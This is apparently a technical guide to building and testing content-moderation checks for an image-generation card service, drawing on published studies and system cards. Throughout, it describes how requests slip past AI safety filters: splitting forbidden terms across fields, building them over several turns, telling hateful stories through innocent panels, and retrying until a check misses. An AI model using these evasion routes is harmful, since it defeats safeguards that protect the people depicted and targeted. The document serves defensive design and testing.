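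The drawback of correlated errors is that they fall repeatedly on the same people. If a classifier wrongly flags a word, it will flag that word on every order, so a portrait photographer may get blocked every week while most customers never notice the filter.

The service can wrongly block fewer innocent orders by requiring higher scores before a field check blocks anything. If it cuts each field's error rate from 0.5% to 0.0625%, the eight fields together add about half a percentage point, and the gate wrongly blocks 1% of innocent orders instead of 4.4%. Each field check then has lower recall, which is tolerable if the whole-prompt check catches most of what the field checks miss.

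Li and colleagues set such thresholds using harmless examples held out of training. For each new prompt, the gate counts how many of the n harmless examples scored at least as high as the prompt, adds one, and divides by n + 1. It blocks the prompt if the result is no higher than the error rate the service will accept. With 1,999 harmless examples and a target of 0.5%, the gate blocks a prompt only when at most nine of them scored at least as high. A target of 0.0625% needs at least 1,599 examples for each field, because with fewer the rule could never block anything. The rule also depends on future orders resembling the examples, so the service should collect new ones before Mardi Gras.

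A second review of blocked orders helps more. If the review corrects nine out of ten wrongful blocks, the 4.4% falls to 0.44%. That correction rate is optimistic if the reviewer is a model similar to the gate and makes similar mistakes. The review will also release some orders that the gate was right to block. If it upholds 95% of correct blocks, the recall of a gate that started at 80% drops to 76%.

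More checks also cost more, although this is rarely the main concern. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety*, the service bills text in records of up to 1,000 characters, and a shorter text counts as a full record. The fox sentence has 88 characters, so checking it once is billed as one record, while eight field checks and a whole-prompt check are billed as nine. The image service can avoid most of the extra cost by checking its menu values once and storing the results until the policy changes.

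### When a suspicious fragment should block an order

A fair objection to checking each field separately is that it can block harmless requests, and this happens in practice. Suppose a customer requests a picture of a fox drinking coffee by entering "espresso" in one field and "shot" in another. A check applied only to "shot" may classify it as violence and refuse the request.

In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit discussions about moderation in six AI tools. They collected 1,123 relevant posts and analysed a random sample of 130, along with 3,839 comments. Users generally found that the tools blocked plainly malicious requests, but for five of the six tools they also described blocks on harmless ones. One person couldn't use the word "headshot" when asking for a portrait. Another got so many warnings "for nothing"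 that they became afraid to try ideas and stopped using the tool.

The study shows what kinds of wrongful blocks occur, but not how common they are now, because people who post on Reddit about moderation are likely to be annoyed by it and the posts date from October 2024 or earlier. Many of the complaints were about moderation that missed context, such as when violence was part of a fantasy story. A check on a single field lacks that context.

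Most field results should only raise suspicion, leaving the decision to the whole-prompt check. In the procedure above, "shot" adds a flag, and the reviewing model then reads the complete sentence about the fox and the espresso and allows it. A single field should block an order only if it contains content that the service forbids in any context, so that no template could make it harmless. Even "purple elephant" doesn't qualify, because it might be lettering on a fox card. For real services, the clearest case is sexual images of children. The entry has to describe that content rather than children in general, because Gao and colleagues found that ordinary requests for pictures of children could also trigger a block.

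If the whole-prompt check simply overruled a flag on a field, the field check would be useless when the full prompt is too long or too diluted, which is when it is needed. A flagged order therefore goes to review even if the whole-prompt check allows it, and the reviewing model gets the flagged field and the short sentence as it was before rewriting. Results from Chen and colleagues support showing the reviewer the flagged text. When they showed six guards only the harmful passage from a long input, recall rose from 48% to 70%, while an equal amount of random surrounding text lowered it to 24%.

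This rule also reduces wrongful blocks. If each of the eight field checks wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent orders, about 3.9% of innocent orders get at least one flag. If the review wrongly blocks one in twenty of those, it adds 0.2 percentage points to the 0.5% wrongly blocked by the whole-prompt check. In total, about 0.7% of innocent orders are blocked, compared with 4.4% if every flag were a block.

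A service doesn't have to refuse every request that remains doubtful. If it runs its own image model, it can weaken the forbidden idea in the encoded prompt and then draw the picture. *CGCE* (2025), one such method, wrongly flagged 2,154 harmless photo captions in a test, but it changed them so little that the pictures stayed faithful to the request. This approach is less dependable when the request really is forbidden. Wang and colleagues' version made 30% to 68% of unsafe pictures safe in their tests, depending on the image model, so the service would still have to check the result.

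The card service can more simply tell the customer what the problem is. Gao and colleagues read the policies of 14 tools. Only 5 clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals covered suspended accounts, not blocked prompts. The University of Chicago's summary of the study recommends better explanations and, where possible, warnings instead of blocks. A message such as "We can't draw purple elephants. Would you like a grey one?" takes one click to answer and lets a customer who ordered a fox report the mistake.

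## Checking requests built up over several turns

A customer who accepts the offer of a grey elephant can then type "now make it purple". The new message doesn't mention an animal, and the picture on the screen is allowed. A gate that checks only the new message will pass it, and the image model, which still has the elephant in its context, will draw a purple one.

Memory turns a session into one long request. If m stands for the customer's messages and p for the pictures made so far, the image model's input at turn t is

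A_t = T(m1, ..., mt, p1, ..., pt−1)

where T is again everything the software does to combine the parts. A gate that judges only mt has a coverage gap at every turn after the first.

Developers can easily create this gap by accident, because the call to the image model may not contain the history. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, explains that an application can continue a session by sending the ID of the previous response. In its example, the first request asks for a cat hugging an otter, and the second contains that ID and the words "Now make it look realistic". A gate reading only the second call would miss the cat and the otter, because OpenAI's servers supply the earlier request. The card service therefore has to keep its own copy of each session.

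*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines this failure for text conversations by three conditions: the session as a whole breaks the policy, every turn scores below the blocking threshold when judged alone, and a score that takes the history into account reaches its threshold. The third condition limits the definition to failures that a gate that used the history could have caught.

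In the elephant session, the last picture breaks the rule by itself. A session can also produce pictures that are each allowed but forbidden together. One card might show a grey elephant beside a full tin of purple paint, and the next an empty tin with purple footprints leading away. Neither shows a purple elephant, but together they clearly imply one. A test that judges mainly the last picture, as the four-turn editing test in *UniSAFE* (2026) does, suits the first kind of session but could miss the violation in the second.

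### Hateful stories in ordinary pictures

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, studied the second kind. They started with 4,151 public posts from a board on the forum 4chan. Two annotators independently picked out the posts that told a story, then the stories that demeaned or threatened a group of people, which left 64. The researchers dropped nine that involved the sexual exploitation of children and rewrote the other 55 as sequences of two to five prompts. Each prompt describes an apparently ordinary scene, and the hateful meaning comes from their sequence.

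The researchers made 330 versions of the 55 stories by combining two languages, English and Chinese, with three visual styles. They ran each version three times on each of five image models from Google and OpenAI, for 4,950 sessions. If a model refused a prompt, they sent the same words once more.

Only 2.2% to 6.2% of sessions failed, depending on the model, even though a single missing picture counted as a failure. Some of these failures may have been technical errors instead of refusals. Human annotators judged 80.4% to 99.0% of the 4,717 completed stories hateful, again depending on the model. The two models with the lowest rates weren't necessarily safer. For one of them, GPT Image 1.5, the rate was 99.0% in English but 66.1% in Chinese. Leng and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to garbled Chinese lettering that obscured the point of the story.

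The researchers called the models through programming interfaces. The companies' own apps may have extra checks and could have stopped more of these stories. OpenAI has also since released newer models. But a business like the card service would use the same kind of interface, so it would probably have got similar results from the models tested.

Leng and colleagues next tested whether safety filters could recognise the finished stories, using 969 hateful sets of pictures and 990 benign ones. They had made each benign story by changing a hateful one as little as possible, keeping the setting and most of the characters but making the plot harmless. Every filter received complete sets, either as separate pictures in order or joined into one tall picture.

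| Check | What it read | Hateful sets caught | Benign sets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Joined picture | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Separate pictures | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | Joined picture | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Separate pictures | 25.9% | 0.4% |
| Q16 | Joined picture | 34.9% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Joined picture | 51.5% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Separate pictures | 67.5% | 0.2% |
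| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after extra training | Separate pictures | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, describing the story first | Joined picture | 80.2% | 0.3% |

The Qwen, Claude and Gemini models are general-purpose, and the other four are dedicated safety tools. The best of those four missed about two thirds of the hateful sets, although it received the whole story. Asking Gemini to describe the story in words before judging it raised recall on joined pictures from 66.7% to 80.2%. The extra training for Qwen used 200 hateful and 200 benign sets, some from the same stories as the test. On stories it hadn't trained on, the trained Qwen model caught 76.7% of hateful sets and wrongly flagged 7.1% of benign ones.

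Leng and colleagues then built a monitor that works during the session. Before the image model generates anything, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reads all the user's prompts so far, in order, and the session ends if Gemini finds hateful intent. On 110 hateful and 110 benign sequences, the monitor had 97.3% recall and a 1.82% false positive rate. In a second version, the user supplies the first picture and the monitor reads it along with the prompts. That version had 92.6% recall and flagged no benign sessions.

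### How much of the improvement comes from the history

The difference in recall between 67.5% and 97.3% can't be attributed to remembering the prompts alone. The monitor checked text while the filters checked pictures, and the prompt-only test used far fewer examples. The monitor also checked each story after every prompt, so it had up to five chances to catch it, while each filter had one.

The version with a supplied picture helps separate these explanations. It used the same 969 hateful and 990 benign sets as the filters, and the same Gemini model as the best filter, so neither the test set nor the model explains why it did better. Its advantage must come from reading the prompts, having several chances, or the way the researchers asked the question. Prompts are probably easier to judge than pictures, since they specify who is in a scene and what text a sign should have. Describing a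 story first also helped, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in turning pictures into words.

The study didn't test the same judge on the newest prompt alone, so we can't tell how many of the hateful sequences a per-message check would have caught. The suppliers' own filters evidently stopped few of them, but those filters may be weaker than the Gemini judge, and an unpleasant line of dialogue in the last scene might look suspicious even without the earlier prompts.

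*DailySafe* (2026), a test of chat models on everyday safety questions, includes something close to the missing control. In 60 cases, the researchers changed one earlier message and kept the final request, the pictures and the model's previous replies the same. In one case, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user has said earlier that the vehicle is 2.26 metres high in one version and 2.00 metres in the other. The four models went along with the user's plan in 3% to 17% of trials when the earlier message made it dangerous, and in 71% to 85% when it didn't. A check that read only the final message couldn't have told the two versions apart. These models were giving advice, not moderating pictures, but the result shows that current models can make good use of an earlier message if they receive it.

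The prompt-only version of the monitor has incomplete coverage too, because it reads what the user typed but not the pictures that came back. If a rewriter adds purple lanterns to a card and the user replies "make the elephant match the lanterns", the word "purple" never appears in the typed messages. The gate needs the rewritten prompts and the earlier pictures as well as the user's messages.

### Wrong alarms in ordinary traffic

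Half the sequences in the prompt-only test were hateful, and 107 of the monitor's 109 flags were correct. On a real service, almost all flags could be wrong. If one session in 10,000 is hateful, a false positive rate of 1.82% produces

9,999 × 0.0182 ≈ 182

wrong alarms for each hateful session, which the monitor will probably also flag. A reviewer who opened 100 flagged sessions would most likely find nothing wrong in any of them.

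The figure of 182 is very uncertain because it is based on only two wrong flags out of 110. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 6.4%, or roughly 20 to 640 wrong alarms. The second version wrongly flagged none of 990 sets, but those sets retell only 55 benign stories, so they are much less informative than 990 unrelated sessions.

The monitor's false alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic. The benign stories were close copies of hateful ones, with similar people in the same places, whereas most customers of a card service want something like a fox in a snowy wood. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in image editing. In a test built around risky subjects, Gemini blocked 14.0% of harmless edits, some of which were meant to hide unsafe content, but it blocked only 3.6% of harmless edits to pictures of neutral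 subjects. If the monitor's rate fell by the same proportion, 182 false alarms would become about 47.

But real traffic can also be harder than test data. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector that looks for signs of a harmful request inside a language model. They set its threshold using harmless AI-written conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel. At that threshold, the detector wrongly flagged more than 90% of 2,000 harmless conversations from real users. The real conversations were longer and messier, and some touched on sensitive subjects. A model that judges the meaning of a session should do better than this detector, but the card service can't know how often its monitor wrongly flags sessions until it runs the monitor on its own traffic. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it would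 need about 3,000 innocent sessions with no flags.

Longer sessions will probably raise the rate of wrong alarms, because the monitor makes a new decision at every turn. If the test sequences had three prompts on average and the errors were independent, 1.82% per session would be about 0.6% per turn, and a session of 20 turns would have an 11.5% chance of a wrong alarm. As with the field checks, the errors will overlap, so the real figure should be lower. But a customer who spends an hour revising a wedding invitation will still be more likely to get a wrong alarm than one who orders a single card.

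Leng and colleagues' monitor ends the session at the first flag, which seems too harsh for a card shop when so many flags are false alarms. The service could instead hold back only the flagged picture, send the session to a slower model for a second check, and let the customer continue from the last approved picture. If the second model cleared 95% of the false alarms, about nine of the 182 would remain.

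### How much history to keep, and when to reset it

The gate should read at least as much of the session as the image model does. If the model receives the last 50 messages and the gate only the last 10, a customer who wrote "everything purple from now on" 20 messages ago can ask for an elephant and will get a purple one. The gate may need more of the session than the model if the policy covers sets of pictures, because a customer still has the first panel of a story after the model stops receiving it.

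If the gate rereads everything at every turn, it reads 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 messages over 20 turns instead of 20. Short typed requests take very little computing time to reread, but pictures take much more. When a session keeps editing one card, it is usually enough to check all the text, the first picture and the latest one, since the latest picture shows what remains of earlier edits. In a picture story, the gate has to check every panel, because each one may matter.

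Text conversations can run much longer, and researchers have tried to shorten what the filter has to read. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) trained filters on conversations compressed into a single message, in formats such as a hyphenated list. The best filter read 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231 and caught 93.8% of attacks. Other systems track the conversation as it goes instead of rereading it. *DeepContext* (2026) describes a memory that the system updates at each message, and Mishra and colleagues keep scores for how far a session has moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information it has gathered, and how readily the model now complies.

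Judging a conversation from compact scores can work less well than reading the full transcript. On 972 conversations that Mishra and colleagues took from human sources, their scorer reached 0.919 out of a possible 1. One ready-made filter reading full transcripts reached 0.997, though another reached only 0.695. A greeting-card session is short enough to read in full, so the card service has little reason to rely on compact scores.

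However, more history doesn't always help, because harmless messages can dilute a harmful one, just as a long description can hide a six-word caption. For the detector that Sheta and colleagues tested, judging each message alone worked best on real conversations with one language model. With a second model, using the full history worked best, but the detector did little better than guessing. As with fields, it makes sense to check the new message alone, then together with the session.

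The gate also has to determine what the next picture will contain, instead of searching the history for forbidden words. A customer might ask for a fox with a purple umbrella and then replace the fox with an elephant. The session now contains "purple" and "elephant", but a grey elephant with a purple umbrella is allowed. Similarly, if the gate blocks "a purple elephant" and the customer settles for a grey one, the forbidden phrase stays in the transcript and could trigger a block on every later request. The software should mark the phrase as refused to show the judge that the image model never received it.

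A reset has to clear the image model's memory and the gate's memory together. If the gate deletes its record of a session after 30 idle minutes but the customer can reopen the session next week, "now make it purple" will work again. The "new card" button is a natural place for a reset if it starts the image model with an empty context. Saved preferences and stored pictures remain after the customer presses the button, so the gate has to read them again.

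Because the gate resets at each new card, it also won't connect two panels of a story that a customer orders as separate cards. The service could link sessions by account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports better recall from linking separate conversations with AI agents, though the method still missed some misuse. For a card shop, the extra storage and false alarms would be hard to justify unless the forbidden stories did serious harm.

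### Pictures carried into a new session

An uploaded picture arrives without the conversation that produced it. A customer might upload a picture of a purple elephant made on another website and write "improve the quality". The session then has only one harmless message and no history to check.

Image editors often fail to block a request when the harmful content is in the picture and the instruction is neutral. Yang and colleagues paired 660 safe and unsafe pictures with nine instructions each, giving 5,940 requests. When the instruction asked for something harmful, Gemini blocked 87.1% of requests and OpenAI's GPT Image blocked 81.6%. When the picture was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, Gemini blocked only 24.2% and GPT Image 22.4%. These were older, cheaper models, gemini-2.5-flash-image and gpt-image-1-mini, so current ones may do better. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that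 people may disagree about whether an editor should refuse to brighten an unsafe picture. The card service clearly should refuse, because the result would be a card with a purple elephant on it.

The gate should judge the uploaded picture and the new message together, and keep the picture available for the rest of the session. Leng and colleagues did this in their second version by giving the judge the original picture at every turn instead of a written summary. A summary such as "an animal in a meadow" would leave out the detail that matters.

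Whether to refuse depends on the picture that will result, so a forbidden upload doesn't always call for a refusal. A customer who uploads a purple elephant and asks for a grey one is trying to follow the rule. The two editors in the study wrongly refused about one in five requests to hide or obscure the harmful part of an unsafe picture.

If the picture came from the card service, the software can look up the session that produced it and give that history to the gate. It can attach an ID to each picture or recognise the file by its hash, though the hash no longer matches once the customer crops or screenshots the picture. The service should treat any picture it can't trace as new.

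### What storing the prompts costs in privacy

The captions customers give a card service mention names, ages, pregnancies and condolences, and many of their photographs show children. The service has to store this material during a session anyway, because the image model needs it. The gate reduces customers' privacy further when it keeps prompts after the session ends, or when staff read them to review an alarm.

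The large AI companies have argued over the same trade-off with their business customers. Some of those customers want zero data retention, meaning the AI company stores neither their prompts nor the answers. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, began requiring 30 days of storage for some of its most capable models. Anthropic called the storage essential for detecting attacks that span several requests and expected the requirement to be unpopular, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

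Both companies have since moved towards automated checks on data that the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company only a limited signal, such as the type of activity. OpenAI's staff can't read the prompts, even after an alarm. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system in which the customer can keep the records in its own cloud account and its own employees review the alarms. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective, says OpenAI began introducing its system on 22 September. Anthropic planned to phase in its own from autumn 2026.

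These designs make reviews harder because a supplier that can't read a flagged session can't tell whether the alarm was wrong unless the customer shares the evidence. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who works on private infrastructure at OpenAI, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining problems. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting.

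The card service can't rely on its supplier to check requests built up over several turns. OpenAI makes customers who choose zero retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. If the card service turned on zero retention to protect Nora's birthday photographs, it would still need its own session history to catch a follow-up request like "now make it purple".

A reasonable policy would be to keep the full history while a customer can still continue the session, then delete it soon after the session closes. The service could keep flagged sessions for perhaps 30 days so that a person can handle an appeal, and record every employee who opens them. For other sessions, it could keep only the verdicts, the policy version and the template version. It could not then investigate a complaint that arrived months later unless the customer supplied the picture. If a customer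 saved a picture and brought it back after the deletion, the service would have no history for it and would have to judge it like any other upload.

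## Checking the finished image as a second barrier

Even if the card service has no history for an uploaded picture, it can still check the new picture before sending it. This output check only has to recognise a purple elephant, regardless of whether "purple" came from Ines's template, the colour of the month, the rewriter or a message typed an hour earlier. It can also catch a purple elephant that nobody requested, such as one the image model adds to a circus scene.

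An output check therefore helps protect against coverage gaps that the developers don't know about. Even if the forgotten "border" field never reaches the input check, a card with purple elephants round the edge still goes through the output check.

The second barrier only works if the software checks every picture before the customer gets it. That includes previews, thumbnails and each picture in a set, since the thinking mode of Images 2.0 can make several from one prompt. The software also has to remove a blocked picture from the session. Otherwise a customer could ask for a change, such as a blue background, and the model would edit a picture that the service had refused to show.

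Some products can't wait for a finished result before showing it to users. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, describes this problem at Runway, which makes video generators. Runway normally checks the inputs, generates the video and checks it before showing it. With live video, people watch while the model is still generating, so Runway designed a system that checks frames during the stream and stops it if one breaks the rules. Viewers may already have seen some of the prohibited content by then. Runway also checks the whole video before anyone can download or share it, because a frame that looks fine alone may be a problem in context.

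Image tools now have a small version of the same problem, because OpenAI added animated GIFs in Images 2.6. If the card service also offered animated GIFs, its output check would need to cover the whole animation, because disallowed content could appear partway through.

### The layers around OpenAI's image tool

OpenAI describes three checks in sequence for Images 2.0. Safety classifiers decide whether to refuse the request before it goes to the image model. If it gets through, a monitor checks all the text and pictures given to the image tool. The monitor is a model that OpenAI trained to reason about the company's content policies. The same monitor then checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

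Images 2.5 has the same sequence, except that a language model makes the first decision. OpenAI says the monitor is trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt as well as about policy. The company also analyzes input images and prompts together to find malicious edits, which could help when a portrait of a colleague and the words "in a swimsuit" are each harmless alone.

These descriptions cover two earlier releases, so a developer assessing Images 2.6 shouldn't assume that the same safeguards or test results apply.

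### What the output check adds

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI then measured whether the prompt check or the image check would have caught each picture graded as a violation. Thinking mode produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to get a larger sample.

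| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Graded as violations | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations the prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violations the image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violations either check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violations both missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In instant mode, the image check caught 129 of the 156 violations that the prompt check missed, or 83%. In thinking mode, it caught 184 of 242, or 76%. These rates are the most useful numbers for deciding whether to add an output check, and they are strong evidence for using both checks, at least on prompts like these.

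Users got forbidden pictures about as often in thinking mode as in instant mode, even though recall was lower in thinking mode. Violations that both checks missed made up 0.84% of all pictures in thinking mode and 0.87% in instant mode. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so it produced far fewer violations to begin with. The remaining ones presumably came from requests whose problem was harder to recognise.

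### How to read the results for Images 2.5

For Images 2.5, OpenAI reported what happened to each test prompt instead of each check's recall. The release has two models, Sunburst and Flare.

| Outcome | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 75.2% | 77.0%* | 79.4%* |
| Blocked | 23.1% | 21.9%* | 19.2%* |
| Unsafe picture shown | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |

OpenAI defines the blocked share, whose full name is "Unsafe Generation Blocked", as prompts that its moderation blocked, with no image shown. Despite the word "Generation", this seems to include requests refused before the model drew anything. OpenAI doesn't count those separately, so readers can't tell from this table how much the output check contributed.

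OpenAI marks higher numbers as better for both safe pictures and blocks, although the three shares add up to 100%. A model that draws more safe pictures leaves less to block, so the drop in blocks from 23.1% to 21.9% does not indicate a weaker gate.

*A Safety Report*, an outside comparison of AI models, describes Google's Nano Banana Pro as changing prompts to produce safer pictures, while Seedream 4.5 mostly either blocks a request or lets a very harmful picture through. On one benchmark, Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52% and Seedream 4.5 had 40%. A service using a model like Seedream 4.5 depends much more on its output check.

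The asterisks mark differences from Images 2.0 that were statistically significant at the 5% level. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits two systems tested on the same prompts because it counts only the prompts where their results differ. Suppose the old system showed 12 unsafe pictures that the new one avoided, and the new one showed 5 that the old one avoided. If the systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 14% of the time, so the difference would have no asterisk.

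None of the differences in unsafe pictures shown had an asterisk. Sunburst's rate was a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but this could be due to chance. Even the differences with asterisks call for some caution, because OpenAI made 60 comparisons across the overall results and nine policy areas without adjusting for the number of tests. If nothing had changed, about three comparisons might have received an asterisk anyway.

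The results for individual policy areas are based on fewer prompts. For extremism, the share of unsafe pictures shown fell from 2.56% to zero, but 2.56% is one in 39, so the improvement may come from a single picture.

OpenAI's moderation blocked more than 99% of the sexual prompts that Sunburst didn't turn into safe pictures, compared with about 78% of those involving violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. The second figure probably rests on only a few dozen prompts, but the difference is large enough to be interesting. A possible reason is that nudity is usually visible in a picture, whereas wrongdoing may depend more on what the picture is for.

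Comparing figures between the two cards is also unreliable. OpenAI's April results for Images 2.0 imply that under 0.9% of test pictures were violations that both checks missed, but its September figure for the same product is 1.64%, so the prompts, the grading or the safeguards must have differed.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary customers either, because OpenAI chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble. Multiplying 1.09% by the 4 billion images people make each week gives about 44 million, but that is not a valid estimate of how many are unsafe. OpenAI also warns that its automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply only to this fixed set of prompts and the configurations it tested.

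### The missing false positive rate

Neither card reports how often the complete system blocks an allowed request, so readers can't tell whether a lower rate of unsafe pictures came from more accurate moderation or from refusing more requests.

Suppose a stricter check at the card service cuts the share of purple elephant requests that succeed from 4% to 2%, but raises the share of innocent orders refused from 3% to 9%. Anyone who saw only the first pair of figures would think the change was a clear success.

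That trade would be reasonable for a rule against sexual images of children but absurd for a rule against purple elephants. The card service should measure both numbers each time it adds a check, including a check on the output.

### When both checks miss the same pictures

Multiplying the miss rates of two checks gives the correct combined rate only if their errors are independent. If an input check and an output check each miss 16% of purple elephants and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.16 × 0.16 = 2.6%, or 26 out of 1,000. But some elephants are harder to judge than others, so the errors may not be independent.

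Suppose 800 of the 1,000 elephants are plainly purple and 200 are mauve. The service means to forbid both, but its written policy doesn't mention mauve, so each check often allows it.

| Elephants | Number | Each check misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly purple | 800 | 40 (5%) | 2 |
| Mauve | 200 | 120 (60%) | 72 |
| All | 1,000 | 160 (16%) | 74 |

Within each group, the errors are independent, since 5% of 5% of 800 is 2 and 60% of 60% of 200 is 72. Yet 74 elephants get past both checks, nearly three times as many as the simple multiplication predicts. The general rule is

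P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

and the last term here is 74 out of 160, or 46%, instead of 16%. A second check's average recall can therefore make it look much more useful than it is.

The results for Images 2.0 are more encouraging. In instant mode, both checks would have missed about 20 violations if their errors were independent, and they actually missed 27. If the prompt check had missed every violation that the image check missed, the number would have been 87. In thinking mode, the expected number under independence was 56 and the actual number was 58. The image check examines the picture and the prompt check examines the request, so it makes sense that they often miss different violations.

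However, these numbers include only pictures that the grader flagged as violations. If the grader and both checks missed pictures of mauve elephants, those pictures would not be counted, and the overlap would look smaller than it was. OpenAI doesn't identify the model it used as a grader. The card service could reduce this problem by having people label a sample of pictures without seeing any model's classification.

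It could also make the checks less alike by using models from different developers or by giving the output check only the picture. Different models won't help with mauve if both follow the same incomplete policy, and adding one line to the policy would probably help more than adding a third check. An outage at a shared supplier, for example, can also make both checks fail together.

Repeated attempts weaken an output check as well. Each time a customer presses "try again", the image model may draw something slightly different, and the check may get it wrong. If it misses 10% of forbidden pictures and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss in ten attempts is

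1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

The service should therefore limit retries after a block, or send further attempts to a slower review.

### What the picture doesn't show

Some rules depend on facts that aren't in the picture, such as whether the person shown consented. A card showing Nora at the beach may look the same whether she ordered it herself or a former partner made it to embarrass her.

The output check also can't reliably determine whether an unfamiliar face belongs to a real person. A model may recognise a president, but not most private people, and a service that built a database of their faces to fix this would create a serious privacy problem. Whether the customer uploaded a photograph is a better clue, and the service has a record of that. Comparing the uploaded picture with the finished one can also reveal what changed. A picture of a woman in a bikini might pass as a swimwear advertisement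 until the check compares it with the original, in which she was fully dressed.

The finished image may not show the customer's intent either. A realistic picture of a flooded high street could be for a film or a false news report. Wording in the prompt such as "a breaking news photo from this morning" may make the purpose clear, but a customer who wants to mislead people needn't say so.

Sometimes the harm depends on whether the information in a picture is correct. OpenAI prompted Images 2.0 for infographics that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and had a bioweapons expert assess the results. In limited cases, the expert found them accurate enough that they might be useful. Even if an output check could read every word of such an infographic, judging it would still require expert knowledge. OpenAI responded by applying a special biological policy to all inputs and outputs,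 and tested its monitor on 772 images of this kind.

Other violations are spread across several pictures, like the hateful stories made from ordinary panels, so checking each new picture alone will miss them.

Giving the output check the assembled prompt, the uploaded pictures and the relevant session history along with the finished image reduces many of these limits. But the output check can then make the same mistakes as the input check. If a long description leads the input check to accept that an elephant is grey, the same description may lead the output check to ignore what is in the picture. The service can avoid some of these mistakes by running the output check twice, first on the picture alone and then with the request, and sending the card to review if either run finds a problem. This costs more and will flag more harmless cards.

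Extra context won't show whether Nora agreed to the card. The service can require customers to confirm that they have permission, though some will lie. It also needs a way for people who never used the service to report pictures of themselves. Tracing a picture's origin helps after it has left the site. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin, and an invisible SynthID watermark to help people identify its pictures. These marks can help show that the flooded high street is artificial, but they don't show whether the person in a picture consented.

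## Testing whether the gate covers every field

No matter how many checks the card service has, its developers still need to find out whether text from the place box reaches any of them. Ordering purple elephants is a poor test, because if one gets through, the developers can't tell whether the gate never received the words or the classifier scored them too low. OpenAI's published test results have the same limitation, because they count the violations each check missed without separating these two causes.

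### A phrase the gate must always block

A better test uses a marker, a harmless phrase that the developers agree the gate must block wherever it appears. Suppose they choose "quagga theremin". A quagga is an extinct kind of zebra and a theremin is an electronic instrument, so customers are unlikely to want both on one card. The gate checks for the marker with a plain text match, so the result doesn't depend on a classifier's judgment. It refuses any request that contains both words, in any order and at any distance, and allows either word alone.

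The match has to run on the text the classifier receives, immediately before the classifier runs. If it ran on the order as it arrived from the website, the test would pass even when the classifier received only the caption.

For each test, a tester fills in an ordinary order, puts the marker in one field and submits it. The gate should refuse the order, and its log should contain the marker and give the marker rule as the reason. Without that log entry, the order might have failed for another reason, such as a timeout or an overlong caption. The tester also submits the same order without the marker and checks that it goes through, because a broken gate that refuses every order could otherwise appear to work.

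Typing the marker into the caption takes a few seconds, but other inputs need some preparation. On a test copy of the site, the developers can add the marker to the colour menu, publish a template that contains it and put it in the wording behind the Mardi Gras preset. To test text that the rewriter adds, they can replace the rewriter with a few lines of code that add the marker to the end of every prompt. They also replace the image model with a stand-in that records its input and returns a blank picture, so a failed test costs almost nothing and shows what the real model would have received.

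Pictures need a separate marker, which can be one picture that the gate recognises by its hash. The developers can submit it as an upload, a saved reference picture and a sketch. Resizing a picture changes its hash, so the marker picture should already have the dimensions that the service uses. If the developers instead wrote "quagga theremin" on a photograph, the gate might misread the writing, and the test would again depend on the quality of a model.

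Harmless markers also avoid a legal problem. A service that forbids sexual images of children can't casually test its gate with requests for them, because a failure might produce an illegal image. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, allows for testing with such material only where national law provides a defence.

### Twelve single tests and 66 pairs

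The card service has twelve text fields to test: style, colour, animal, place, caption, the template's fixed text, the wording behind the style, the exclusion prompt, saved preferences, comments, earlier messages and the rewriter's output. Putting the whole marker in each field in turn takes twelve tests and will reveal any field the gate skips completely.

A gate that judges every field separately would pass all 12, because the field with the marker contains both words. The testers therefore split the marker, with "quagga" in one field and "theremin" in another. The number of ways to choose two fields from twelve is

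12 × 11 / 2 = 66

and the testers don't have to swap the words, because the rule ignores their order. To test earlier messages with the caption, for example, a tester asks for a quagga card and then requests a new caption that mentions a theremin. The gate should refuse all 66 pairs, and each log entry should show that the whole-prompt check received both words together.

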